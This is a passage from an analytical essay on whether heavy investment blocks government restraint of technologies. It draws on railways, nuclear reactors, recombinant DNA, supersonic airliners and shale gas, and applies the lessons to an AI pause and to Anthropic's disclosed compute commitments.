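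The rules may not last either. Americans' support for financial regulation began to decline soon after 2012, as the economy recovered. In June 2017, with share prices at record levels, the House passed a bill to remove central parts of Dodd-Frank.

### Rules that arrive after the damage

Reforms passed after a banking crash can still prevent the next one. Many advocates of an AI pause fear an irreversible loss of control, after which new rules would come too late.

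An AI investment crash could come before any such harm. If each year carries a constant 10% chance of a crash and 1% chance of an irreversible disaster, the crash comes first about nine times in ten. It would give governments a chance to act while developers had less money for training. But after the financial crises that Dagher studied, governments mainly regulated banks and credit, where the losses had occurred. After an AI crash, they might limit borrowing for data centres without restricting the training of more capable models. If they did restrict training, they might loosen those limits in the next boom.

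Before a boom begins, governments that want restraint could give an independent agency the power to impose it. While Spain's politicians ignored the housing bubble, its central bank made banks set aside extra reserves as lending grew. The reserves cushioned the first losses but were too small to prevent the crisis.

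## Railways and nuclear power: regulation during two investment booms

In Britain in the 1840s and the United States in the 1960s and 1970s, governments tried to regulate a new technology while investors were putting large sums into it. Britain's government gave up vetting new railways just before Parliament approved the largest wave of them. American regulators tightened the rules on nuclear reactors without halting the boom, and electricity companies later abandoned nearly half of the reactors they had ordered.

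### What railway investors expected and owed

By 1844 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway, and promoters said engineers had learned to build new lines much more cheaply. The lines Parliament approved in 1845 were supposed to cost about £16,000 a mile, less than half as much as existing ones, according to *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual* (Odlyzko, 2016). Most people also thought railways would make their money by linking large cities. The Manchester and Leeds Railway expected its passengers to travel 31 miles on average, but in early 1843 they travelled 14.

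Odlyzko uses the companies' plans and investors' hopes for profit to estimate that investors around 1845 expected railway lines to cost an average of £23,000 a mile and bring in revenue of about £3,000 a mile each year. By 1853, the lines had cost £38,900 a mile and were bringing in about £2,500. If running costs took a third of revenue, as investors assumed, the annual return was about 4% instead of the expected 9%.

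Individuals provided nearly all the money for the railways, and they mostly bought shares instead of lending. But the shares worked rather like debts, because a buyer paid a deposit of about 10% and the company could demand the rest later. Someone who put down £200 for £2,000 of shares might still owe £1,800 after the price had collapsed. Odlyzko (2010) reports in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* that railway investment peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, when the national government's budget was about £50 million.

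### Gladstone's Act of 1844

William Gladstone, a future prime minister, then ran the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for railways. He feared that railway companies were becoming local monopolies. In 1844 a parliamentary committee recommended that the state should be able to buy a new line, or cut its fares, 15 years after authorising it. Gladstone's own father held £213,000 in shares in 1843, much of it in railways, according to *Railway regulation in 19th Century Britain* (Bailey, 2003).

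Existing lines had some protection before the companies began to lobby. Robert Peel, the prime minister, told the House of Commons that Parliament might regret the powers it had granted the companies, but that they had invested "on the faith of Parliament". Gladstone's bill then applied the state's power to buy railways only to future lines. Past investment mattered here because politicians saw it as one side of a bargain that seemed unfair to break, whether or not the investors had influence.

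The companies fought the bill anyway. According to Hansard, the parliamentary record, one member asked for a delay on behalf of the owners of £80 million to £100 million of capital. Peel replied by reading out a letter from a Deptford grocer who owned railway shares. The railway's directors had asked the grocer to lobby every member of Parliament he could against the bill, and he had told them he supported it.

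Gladstone had to compromise. The final Act, as Bailey describes it, let the state intervene only after 21 years, and only where a railway earned more than 10% a year. In 1865, when the 21 years were up, railways were earning about 4%, so the power was of little use. But the Act also required companies to run a cheap, covered train every weekday at a penny a mile, and this rule took effect. The lobbying mainly weakened the controls that threatened profits.

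Parliament even added a control during the boom, agreeing in May 1845, with hardly any dissent, that every new railway act should leave fares open to later revision. Edward Strutt, the official who introduced another regulatory bill in 1847, pointed out that promoters had put this clause into their own bills without complaint (Hansard's *Railways Bill*). Now they objected that he was breaking the bargain of 1844. Strutt was arguing for his own bill, but the change in attitude makes sense. A company that needs permission to build will accept a limit that may never apply, and it has more reason to object once it has built the line.

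### The board that vetted new lines

None of these measures limited how much companies could build. The closest thing to a limit was a Railway Board within the Board of Trade, created in August 1844 and led in practice by Lord Dalhousie. It examined each proposed line and advised Parliament whether to approve it. On 11 July 1845, Dalhousie told the House of Lords that the board would no longer judge the merits of any line, partly because of "the feeling which had been evinced by Parliament" (Hansard's *Railways and the Board of Trade*).

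| Year | Miles of railway that Parliament authorised | Regulation and markets |
|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | Interest in railway shares begins to rise |
| 1844 | 805 | Gladstone's Act passes and the Railway Board begins work |
| 1845 | 2,700 | The Board stops judging the merits of lines |
| 1846 | 4,538 | Parliament decides without the Board's advice |
| 1847 | 1,354 | Railway shares crash |
| 1850 | 8 | Hardly anyone proposes a new line |

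Money was part of the reason the Board ended. In June 1845 Peel wrote to Dalhousie about an "active canvass by powerful companies" and about members who were ready to vote without having read the evidence. But many members also opposed the Board because they thought Parliament alone should decide such questions. The Spectator reported that Charles Buller had similarly objected that Gladstone's bill gave ministers control that belonged to Parliament. The Times complained that Dalhousie and his colleagues knew too little about railways. Lord Brougham, who was delighted to see the Board go, thought its reports encouraged gambling.

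It is also unclear how much the Board had held back new lines. Dalhousie said that the Commons had decided on 151 of the lines the Board had examined and had directly reversed the Board's opinion on only six. His printed totals don't quite add up, but Odlyzko also finds that Parliament followed most of the Board's advice. Yet Parliament passed 49% of the schemes that reached its committees in 1845, when it had that advice, and the same share in 1846, when it did not.

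Odlyzko concludes that ending the Board's reviews made little difference. The equal pass rates only partly support him, because the number of schemes had more than doubled. Passing the same share meant approving more than twice as many railways, and a board worried about the total might have become stricter. On the other hand, the Board had favoured some of the direct lines between cities that engineers later considered a mistake. Peel loved direct lines too, and kept praising them even after leaving office, although he had said in January 1846 that he worried railways were taking too much capital from other industries.

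Some railway investors did not want new lines, which could take traffic from the lines they already owned. Opponents dragged out the hearings. By July 1845, one proposed railway from London to York had spent about 14 weeks in committee.

### Members of Parliament who traded votes

Parliament had tried to keep its members' interests out of these decisions. Five-member committees chose which lines to approve, and nobody could sit on a committee judging a line that he had invested in or that crossed his constituency. But two members could still help each other. In 1846 Viscount Pollington, whose constituency stood to gain from a line through Pontefract, sat on the committee judging a line through Guildford. Ross Mangles, who represented Guildford and had invested several thousand pounds in that line, sat on the committee judging the Pontefract line, and both lines passed.

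To find out how common such trades were, *Private Benefits, Public Vices* (Esteves and Geisler Mesevage, 2021) mapped which members judged lines that mattered to which colleagues. It used the routes of the proposed lines and shareholder lists, which named 42 members as investors in 1845 and 120 in 1846. It then tested whether members did better when the colleagues they could trade with also did well. Members had bought their shares before they knew who would sit on which committee, so they could hardly have planned their investments around a trade.

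Esteves and Geisler Mesevage estimate that vote trading added about 37 railways in each of 1845 and 1846. These made up 34% of the lines approved in the first year and 16% in the second, or nearly a quarter of the total. After approval, listed companies that could have benefited from a trade were worth about 16% less than comparable listed companies. Assuming that unlisted companies did no better, investors lost between a third of 1% and 1% of a year's national output because of the trades.

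The committees didn't record individual votes, so these figures are inferred from patterns in the results. The Board's advice, the only independent measure of a line's quality, exists only for 1845, and allowing for it didn't change the finding much. A member might have traded votes to protect his shares or because his constituents wanted a station, and the estimates don't separate these motives. This is a larger problem for the present question, because the second motive doesn't depend on past investment. Lines that could have benefited from trades also had no more members of Parliament among their investors than other lines did.

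Members who had bought shares could lose money if Parliament refused a line. A failed company's creditors could sue them for its debts, even if they had already sold their shares. But they had usually paid only a deposit, so most of their potential gains and losses were still in the future. The vote trading is good evidence that financial and local interests weakened Parliament's scrutiny, but weaker evidence that money already spent did so.

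### After the railway crash

Railway shares collapsed in 1847 and kept falling until late 1849. According to Esteves and Geisler Mesevage, the economic historians Gareth Campbell and John Turner found that investors had not recovered their losses well into the 1850s. The novelist Charlotte Brontë wrote that her railway shares, which had started at £50 each and reached £120, were down to £20.

Companies kept building anyway. Even in 1850, they invested more than in any year before 1845. Odlyzko explains that they had already spent so much that finishing the lines for a small return seemed better than getting nothing. That reasoning was not necessarily a sunk-cost mistake.

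Railway lines were easier to abandon before construction began. By the end of 1852 Parliament had authorised about 11,500 miles in Britain, but companies were running only 6,805 miles in 1853. Falling share prices and a shortage of cash had limited construction, which the Railway Board had been unable to do. But they were a poor substitute for regulation, because a line's ability to raise money had little to do with its value to the public.

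### Reactors sold at a loss

American electricity companies, or utilities, had seen demand double about every ten years and expected this to continue. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build a nuclear plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of about $66 million, and the buyer announced that its electricity would be cheaper than power from coal. General Electric and its rival Westinghouse sold about a dozen plants on such terms. Later estimates put their combined losses at up to $1 billion. Both companies were willing to lose money to create a market, hoping that later reactors would cost less to build.

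In *Light Water* (1978), Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian argue that buyers mistook manufacturers' fixed prices and forecasts for evidence of what reactors cost. Utilities ordered about 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967, after manufacturers had stopped offering fixed prices. At the start of 1967, no American utility had run a reactor as large as 300 megawatts, but some of those on order were to produce more than 1,000. The US Energy Information Administration later found that plants begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about twice their original estimates, after adjusting for inflation.

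Utilities paid for the reactors by selling bonds and shares. These looked like safe investments because state regulators normally let utilities charge customers for the cost of a plant plus a profit. In 1957 Congress had also limited the industry's liability for a nuclear accident to $560 million, so the owners and their lenders would not have to pay for damage above that amount.

Nearly all the orders were for light water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel. *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (Cowan, 1990) traces their dominance to the US Navy, which chose this design for its submarines. Builders then gained far more experience with it than with rival designs, which might have turned out better. This is the kind of lock-in that Arthur modelled. It led utilities to stay with one type of reactor but did not ensure that they would go on buying reactors.

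### Doubts about emergency cooling

A reactor's fuel stays hot after shutdown. If a large pipe bursts and the cooling water escapes, emergency pumps have to flood the core before it melts. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed nuclear power. By 1966, its advisers had realised that a melting core in one of the new, larger reactors might break through the building meant to contain it, so safety depended much more on emergency cooling than before.

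In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long. Steam pressure kept the cooling water away from the core, and most of the water escaped through the broken pipe. The Commission said the model was too unlike a real reactor to show whether the cooling would work. In June 1971, it published temporary rules instead of pausing new licences until larger tests were ready. The rules required utilities to show by calculation that the metal around the fuel would stay below 2,300°F in an accident.

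The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the Commission, called for a halt to new licences. Public hearings ran from January 1972 into 1973 and produced more than 20,000 pages of transcript. Some of the government's reactor experts testified that they doubted the calculations. In December 1973 the Commission lowered the limit to 2,200°F and made the required calculations stricter, which forced some plants to run at reduced power. It never imposed the halt, and utilities ordered about 80 more reactors in 1972 and 1973 while the dispute continued.

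The boom had made careful review harder. The Commission's licensing and inspection workload rose by about 600% between 1965 and 1970, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (2010) by J. Samuel Walker and Thomas Wellock, historians at the agency that later took over the Commission's regulatory work. Financial supervisors fell behind similarly during the 1990s share boom. Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992) describes regulators who took safety seriously but also worried about delaying plants that the country seemed to need.

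A memo from September 1972 is more direct evidence of the role of past investment. One of the Commission's safety experts had proposed that it stop approving containment buildings that relied on water or ice to absorb steam. Joseph Hendrie, a senior colleague, found the idea attractive but wrote that the design was already so widely accepted that reversing course could end nuclear power. He said a reversal would call licensed plants into question, block others under review, and cause "more turmoil than I can stand thinking about". Hendrie later chaired the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over regulation in 1975.

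Here an official directly describes the mechanism in the claim about AI. But this is one memo, and it was about containment, not emergency cooling. On cooling, the Commission's engineers had a reasonable case that real reactors would behave better than the model predicted, and larger tests from 1978 onwards largely supported them. But the Commission had kept issuing licences for years before those results existed.

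### Cancelled orders and the default in Washington State

Utilities cancelled about 120 reactors, including every one ordered between 1974 and 1978. At first, the main reason was slower growth in electricity demand rather than worries about safety. After the oil crisis of 1973, that growth fell from about 7% a year to between 2% and 3%. A utility must double its capacity in ten years if demand grows 7% a year, but add only 22% if it grows 2%, so many of the plants on order were no longer needed.

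High interest rates also hurt nuclear power, because a reactor takes years to build and earns nothing until it is finished. A utility that borrows $1 billion and pays nothing for ten years owes $1.6 billion at 5% interest and $3.1 billion at 12%. New safety rules added to this cost by requiring changes to half-built plants and lengthening construction.

In March 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted after operators misread what was happening and turned down the emergency cooling. Regulators stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year and then tightened their rules. The accident cannot explain the whole retreat from nuclear power, since utilities had already cancelled more than 40 reactors. Most of these earlier cancellations are poor evidence that governments can restrain a technology during a boom, because the utilities were trying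 to limit their own losses. They do show that large commitments don't guarantee a project will continue.

The Washington Public Power Supply System, a public agency in Washington State, had some of the firmest commitments. It planned five reactors, whose expected cost rose from about $4 billion to about $24 billion. To pay for the fourth and fifth, it sold $2.25 billion of bonds backed by contracts with 88 local utilities, which had promised to pay even if the reactors never produced electricity. AI developers similarly promise to pay for computing capacity they may not use.

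The contracts made borrowing easy for years. In November 1981, however, the state's voters approved a measure requiring public votes on bonds for large energy projects. The agency abandoned the two reactors in January 1982, when it could no longer raise the money to continue. In June 1983 the state's supreme court ruled that the Washington utilities had never had the authority to sign the contracts, so courts would not enforce the promises lenders had relied on. The agency defaulted the following month, then the largest municipal bond default in American history. By then, customers facing much higher bills had also turned against the project.

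### Shoreham

The Shoreham plant on Long Island is a better test of restraint, because a government stopped a finished reactor from operating. Jerry Ross and Barry Staw studied it in *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (1993). In Staw's earlier experiment, students kept funding a failing division, but Shoreham involved much more than one manager's reluctance to admit a mistake. When the Long Island Lighting Company announced the plant in 1966, it expected to spend about $75 million. By the time the company gave up the plant in 1989, the cost had passed $5 billion.

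Ross and Staw find that the project continued for different reasons at different times. Early on, forecasts of demand and cost made the plant look worthwhile. Later, it continued because executives had defended it in public and the company had organised much of its work around it. By the 1980s, the company had reason to continue even if the plant was a bad investment. It had spent so much that abandoning the plant could have bankrupted it, especially if regulators refused to let it charge customers for a reactor that never ran.

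After the Three Mile Island accident, federal rules required a workable plan for evacuating people near each nuclear plant, which gave opponents the power to stop Shoreham. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that no such plan could work on a long, crowded island and refused to take part in one. New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, supported the county. The company finished the plant and tested it at low power, and in April 1989 federal regulators licensed it to run at full power.

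By then the company had agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar. In return, regulators let it raise electricity prices year after year, so its customers paid for much of a plant that would never supply them. The agreement removed the company's main reason to resist closing the plant. Without the money from higher prices, the state would probably have had to choose between letting the plant open and letting the company fail. Covering an indebted AI developer's bills during a pause might likewise remove its main reason to resist.

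## Technologies that were restrained, and how much had been invested by then

If past investment defeats restraint, people should be able to restrain a technology mainly before much has been invested in it. Three technologies allow a rough test. Biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, and the first American company to commercialize the technique opened two years later. The US Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner in 1971, after the government had spent nearly $1 billion on it, while Britain and France continued with theirs. New York banned shale drilling in 2014, while drilling continued in neighboring Pennsylvania.

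### Gene splicing before there was an industry

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s, biologists in California learned to put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), one of these experiments heightened fears that genes for cancer or drug resistance could cross into new species and escape from the laboratory.

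In July 1974 a group of leading biologists published a letter asking colleagues to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The National Institutes of Health, the US agency that paid for much of the research, issued formal guidelines in 1976.

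The money at stake in 1974 was mostly public research grants, and the people who stood to lose were biologists facing some months of delay. But they already hoped that bacteria could make medicines such as insulin. The experiment that worried biologists also encouraged entrepreneurs, and Stanford University applied for a patent on the technique during the pause. That biologists paused despite the prospect of a valuable prize counts a little against Amodei's version of the claim, that the prize alone makes restraint very difficult, though they gave up only a few months of work.

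Genentech, the first American company to exploit recombinant DNA, opened in 1976 and went public in 1980. The National Institutes of Health began easing its guidelines in 1979 and relaxed them quickly in the early 1980s. The historian Susan Wright attributes much of this to commercial pressure. Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, traces the rise and fall of the controls in the United States and Britain. Her book *Molecular Politics* dates a "cloning gold rush" to 1979–1982, as the American rules loosened.

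Many of the scientists say that new evidence had lowered the estimated risk. In 1977, for example, infectious disease specialists concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of bacteria could not cause an epidemic. Fredrickson (1991), who ran the National Institutes of Health at the time, gives an insider's account in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*.

The timing can't settle the disagreement, because the evidence and the companies appeared together. Several countries relaxed their rules at about the same time, perhaps because of the same studies or because each feared losing the industry to the others. Some of the biologists who judged the evidence had also begun working for the new companies or owning shares in them. Decades of gene splicing without a known epidemic suggest that they judged the risk correctly, but they might have relaxed the rules more slowly if nobody had been waiting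 to sell the products. The episode probably delayed research by two or three years at most.

Rules can also attract investment. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated hearing on recombinant DNA, and a board of citizens then spent months drafting local research guidelines. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* credits those rules with helping to make Cambridge a world centre of biotechnology. Companies may have preferred a city with settled rules to one that might still impose a ban.

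### The American supersonic airliner

President Kennedy committed the government to a supersonic airliner in June 1963. By the time Lyndon Johnson was president, the government had agreed to pay 90% of the development cost. Supporters later claimed that exports would improve the US trade balance by up to $22 billion over 20 years and that selling 500 aircraft would earn the Treasury a $1 billion profit. But according to *The Supersonic Transport* (2019), the institute that supplied Kennedy's market estimates had already found "no economic justification" for the programme.

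Kennedy named three dangers that could justify stopping: unsolved technical problems, poor economics, and too much disturbance from the sonic boom, the explosive noise that a supersonic aircraft makes along its whole path. By 1969 all three had occurred. Boeing had abandoned its original design as too heavy, but the new one weighed more than twice Kennedy's target and would have made a louder boom than the "close range thunder or explosion" his proposal had warned of. The government had tested weaker booms on Oklahoma City eight times a day for five months in 1964. More than 15,000 people complained, and 27% of the residents polled did not think they could learn to live with the noise.

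President Nixon commissioned two reviews of the supersonic transport programme in 1969. Panels of officials reported unfavourably, and a group of outside experts recommended ending the contracts. Nixon continued the programme and kept the experts' report secret. *The Supersonic Transport* describes an informal alliance between the Federal Aviation Administration, Boeing and the two senators from Washington, Boeing's home state. By then, hardly anyone in government with direct responsibility for the project would seriously consider stopping it. This lock-in lasted until people outside the alliance became involved.

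In December 1969, the Senate voted 58 to 22 to keep funding the aircraft. A year later, it voted 52 to 41 to end the funding. The government had spent more by the second vote, so the sum already invested cannot explain the change. Earth Day, a nationwide environmental protest, had taken place in April 1970, and a White House environmental adviser had testified that a fleet of these aircraft might damage the ozone layer. 1970 was also an election year, and the request for new money had risen from $96 million to $290 million.

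After a vote in 1967, Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington state boasted that he could have taken half of the opposition's 19 votes if he had needed them. An aide later explained that trading votes and pressuring colleagues work when an issue is not prominent. By 1970, however, Magnuson's colleagues had to worry about their own voters. Bell (1974) points out in *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* that a change in procedure increased the pressure in the House of Representatives. The House had previously decided many amendments without recording how each member voted. In March 1971 it used a new recorded vote and rejected the supersonic transport by 217 to 203.

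The Senate agreed a week later, by 51 to 46. NZPA-Reuter reported that the government had spent $864 million and that settling its contracts would bring the total to $1.1 billion. Finishing and testing two prototypes would have cost another $484 million. Stopping would cost about $236 million, so it saved only about $250 million, roughly half of what remained to be spent on the prototypes. Congress stopped even though existing commitments had made stopping much less attractive.

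Money already spent did influence some members. Bell wrote to nearly 400 current and former members of Congress in 1974 to ask about their votes, which they were recalling three years later. One representative had switched to supporting the aircraft because the government had gone four-fifths of the way, and another because it was too involved financially to pull out. Others had switched to opposing it because they didn't want to throw good money after bad. The four-fifths argument would be sensible if the last fifth paid for a finished aircraft, but it would have paid only for prototypes. Airlines would have needed billions of dollars' worth of further work before they could fly passengers. The economist Paul Samuelson told senators that if $800 million "thrown down the drain" justified continuing, $1.8 billion would justify it even more.

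Supporters warned of mass unemployment. Unions and manufacturers advertised 150,000 jobs, and other estimates reached 400,000. The economist Wassily Leontief expected fewer than 3,000 new jobs in the near future, and Boeing counted only 4,800 existing jobs in Seattle. When the Department of Transportation sent each member of Congress a map of the contracts his state could expect, an economist working with the opponents made another map showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they received. Boeing laid off 7,500 people at once, according to HistoryLink. But the losses fell mainly on a few companies and places.

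In May 1971 the House voted to revive the supersonic transport project, but the Senate refused. Senators then voted 92 to 3 to approve termination payments to the manufacturers and airlines (The Press, *S.S.T. Vote*, 1971).

The votes were only partly a decision to restrain a harmful technology. Bell concludes that neither the environmental nor the economic opponents could have won alone, and members who switched to opposing the project gave economic reasons more often than environmental ones. The Federal Aviation Administration's 1972 ban on sonic booms over land is a clearer example of restraint. By then, no American manufacturer had a supersonic airliner to protect.

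### Why Britain could not leave Concorde

Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build a supersonic airliner, Concorde, together. The draft Britain was considering that July covered only further studies, capped at £50,000. In early November it became an agreement to design an aircraft, and by the end of the month it covered production too, according to Owen's *Concorde* (2002). The final text, the UK Government's *Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963), is a treaty that splits the work, spending and sales revenue equally. None of its seven short articles sets out how a country can leave.

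In October 1964, when Britain was short of foreign currency, its new government tried to withdraw from the Concorde treaty with France. It then learned that France might claim heavy damages. *A Treaty too Far?* (Johnman and Lynch, 2002) reports the argument that cancelling would probably cost more than continuing. In January 1965 the aviation minister, Roy Jenkins, told the Commons that he still had doubts but Britain would stand by the treaty. Hansard (1965) also records his estimate that the project would cost British taxpayers at least £140 million.

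The minister's figure for Britain's entire future bill, £140 million, was about $390 million at the exchange rate of the time. That was less than half of what the United States had already spent when it gave up its own aircraft. The agreement Britain had signed bound it long before it had spent very much. No court ever ruled on what Britain would have owed if it had withdrawn, and contracts that look firm can fail in court, as those behind Washington State's reactors did. But the British government was not willing to risk a ruling against it.

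The treaty doesn't fully explain why Britain and France kept building Concorde. By early 1974 officials from both countries had agreed that the market for it had virtually disappeared, which gave Britain legal grounds to withdraw. But that July the British prime minister and the French president decided to finish the 16 aircraft already under way and build no more. They probably also wanted to avoid embarrassment and job losses. In 1970 a British editor had told Congress that cancellation would eliminate 60,000 jobs. Spending eventually exceeded £1.7 billion, ten times the original estimate, and the two national airlines received 14 of the 16 aircraft practically free.

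Britain's Public Accounts Committee later criticised the decision to commit to the whole project in one stage, with no points at which either country could withdraw. Congress could stop the American aircraft at any budget vote by refusing more money, whereas Britain would have had to break an agreement. Developers and cloud companies could write similar exits into their compute commitments, such as a right to suspend payments if a government orders a pause, and this would be much easier before signing than afterwards.

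### What difference the rival made

Competition from Concorde helped to sustain the American supersonic aircraft programme. Kennedy announced the programme one day after the airline Pan American said it had ordered six Concordes. Horwitch (1982), in *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program*, finds that for years afterwards supporters cited the foreign threat whenever their other arguments failed. Most senior officials doubted that Concorde would succeed commercially, but they couldn't rule out that it might. The president of the airline TWA said in 1966 that he would love to skip Concorde but would have to buy it if the American aircraft fell further behind.

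In January 1966 Stephen Enke, an economist at the Pentagon, went to London and Paris to explore whether the United States and the Anglo-French Concorde partners could slow their supersonic airliner programmes in proportion, so that neither side lost ground. Some AI developers say they would accept a shared pause of this kind. The British press learned of the talks, American aviation officials campaigned against the idea, and nothing came of it. Enke thought the British were reluctant partners in Concorde, but the French saw it as a matter of national prestige.

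The rivalry between Concorde and the American supersonic airliner did not determine how either programme ended. Congress stopped funding the American aircraft while Concorde was already making test flights, and Britain and France continued after their main rival was cancelled. Fear of a competitor probably delayed the American cancellation by several years.

### Shale gas in New York and Pennsylvania

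In 2008 New York's governor, David Paterson, imposed a moratorium on fracking for shale gas while the state studied its effects on health and the environment. Six years later, a month after winning re-election, his successor Andrew Cuomo turned the moratorium into a ban. The health commissioner said significant questions about risks to the public remained unanswered. According to Scientific American's *Fracking Banned in New York*, the studies seemed to show that companies could drill safely but often did not.

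Landowners near the Pennsylvania border lost the royalties they had hoped for, and their towns lost possible tax revenue. Barclay Damon, a law firm critical of the ban, writes in *NYS Ban on Hydraulic Fracturing* that a single drilling site can generate more than $100,000 a year in taxes in some cases. But the landowners and towns had not yet received any of this money, and no shale workforce had developed in the state. The moratorium had kept a drilling industry from forming while officials decided whether they wanted one.

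Pennsylvania had no such moratorium, and its shale boom was one of the fastest in the country. DeSmog's *As New York Bans Fracking, Calls for Moratorium in Pennsylvania Grow Stronger* (2014) reported that the state auditor had called the state's record-keeping on the industry "egregiously poor" and warned that regulators could not keep up with demand. Nuclear regulators had also fallen behind. Environmental groups wanted Pennsylvania to follow New York, but the incoming governor, Tom Wolf, preferred to tax the gas. Green (2014), in *New York Embraces Politics, Fear With Fracking Ban*, written for the oil industry's main lobby group, quotes Wolf's spokesman saying that Wolf opposed a ban and wanted the state to attract investment and jobs. Once in office, Wolf proposed the tax repeatedly, but the legislature never passed it.

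The two states differed in more than how early drilling began. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that New York had far less gas within easy reach, healthier public finances and stronger opposition to fracking. Susan Christopherson, an economic geographer at Cornell University, thought Cuomo had made "a political and an economic calculation too". Companies drill most where there is most gas, which is also where a ban costs most. Comparing the two states therefore can't establish whether Pennsylvania resisted a ban because of the wells it already had or because of the gas still underground.

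Pennsylvania's boom also reduced what New York gave up with its ban. New Yorkers could still burn gas from across the border, and some already had jobs connected with the drilling there. A country that banned the training of new AI models might similarly go on using foreign ones. But it would give up more than New York did if advanced AI brought military power, which shale gas does not.

### Comparing the cases

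The table sets these decisions beside the earlier ones on railways and nuclear power. The sums are in the money of the time.

| Decision | Invested by then | Expected gains | Who stood to lose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974 | Public research grants | New medicines | Biologists | Short pause, then rules that later loosened |
| American supersonic airliner, 1971 | $864 million | Up to $22 billion in trade over 20 years | Boeing, its suppliers and workers | Congress ended it |
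| Concorde, 1964–65 | Two years of early design work | Sales of perhaps 150 aircraft | Aircraft makers, and Britain if France sued | Britain stayed in |
| New York shale, 2014 | Very little drilling | Royalties, local taxes and jobs | Landowners in one region | Ban |
| Pennsylvania shale, 2014 | Thousands of wells | Royalties, taxes and jobs | Landowners, drillers and workers across much of the state | Drilling continued |
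| British railways, 1845 | About 2,000 miles of line | Returns of about 9% a year | Shareholders, including members of Parliament | The Railway Board stopped vetting new lines |
| American reactors, 1971–73 | Dozens built or on order | Cheap electricity | Utilities and manufacturers | Stricter rules but no halt |
| Shoreham reactor, 1989 | Over $5 billion | Electricity for Long Island | The utility and its customers | Closed before commercial service |

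Governments can restrain a technology even after heavy investment. They stopped the Shoreham reactor and the American airliner after spending on each had reached hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, while Britain failed to leave Concorde when it had spent comparatively little. Early restraint was still easier, as Collingridge's dilemma implies, because the biologists and New York's officials had no established industry to close down.

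The outcomes fit better with who held the stake than with how much had been invested. The losses from cancelling Boeing's airliner fell mainly on one industry and a few places, while taxpayers everywhere would have paid to continue it. In Pennsylvania, landowners and workers across much of the state gained from drilling. Some members of Parliament who judged proposals for new railways owned railway shares. Restraint was also easier when somebody else covered the losses. Long Island's electricity customers paid for much of Shoreham, and Congress compensated the airliner's manufacturers. But this explanation is easy to fit afterwards, because every large project has winners and losers, and a historian who knows the result can decide which of them mattered.

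The presence of a rival explains these decisions least well. Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner and New York banned fracking while competitors went ahead, and Concorde continued after its main rival was cancelled. But neither supersonic airliners nor shale gas offered the winner anything like the lasting military or economic dominance that some people expect from AI.

Eight decisions are too few to separate these explanations, and they are not a random sample. Historians studied them because something dramatic happened, and their outcomes were known before they were included here. The projects that governments stopped also looked like poor investments by then. The airliner would probably have lost money, Shoreham had cost far more than its owners planned, and a glut of gas had reduced the value of what New York gave up. In none of the eight did a government halt a technology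 while it was making large profits and most investors still expected more.

An AI pause might have to do that. If the airliner had brought in the full $22 billion, it would have added about $1.1 billion a year, roughly a tenth of 1% of American output in 1971. In modeling AI, Jones considers growth of 10% a year. The private companies building AI also don't depend on yearly funding from Congress, so legislators who wanted to stop them would have to pass a law.

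## What AI developers and cloud companies have committed to pay

An AI developer that stopped training would still have to settle its contracts, as Congress did when it ended the supersonic airliner program. Anthropic's prospectus, the document US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, gives an unusually detailed account of what such a company owes. Anthropic filed it in October 2026 and updated the figures in November.

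*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion serving its customers. Anthropic had also promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud capacity in the coming years, or up to $750 billion including chip leases. By 10 November the total had reached $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). New and enlarged contracts explain part of the rise. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the commitment to Google alone grew from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week.

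Of the $895.4 billion Anthropic has committed to pay, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months from October 2026, and $451.6 billion, including that sum, is due by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. About $213.8 billion of the total may never come due, because it belongs to arrangements that include a right to terminate or that begin only if certain conditions are met, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic also expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts that are excluded from the total because they have no fixed price.

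### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). If it uses less, it pays the difference. It must also pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion. Anthropic can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaks it, and the Microsoft contract only if Microsoft breaks it or hasn't delivered the capacity. Neither exception covers a pause in training, even one that a government orders. A court might still excuse Anthropic, as one excused the utilities in Washington State.

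Anthropic's customers have committed to pay far less. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of signed sales still to deliver, little more than 1% of what it has since promised its suppliers. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). If a rival released a much better model during a pause, Anthropic could lose income within weeks while its bills stayed the same.

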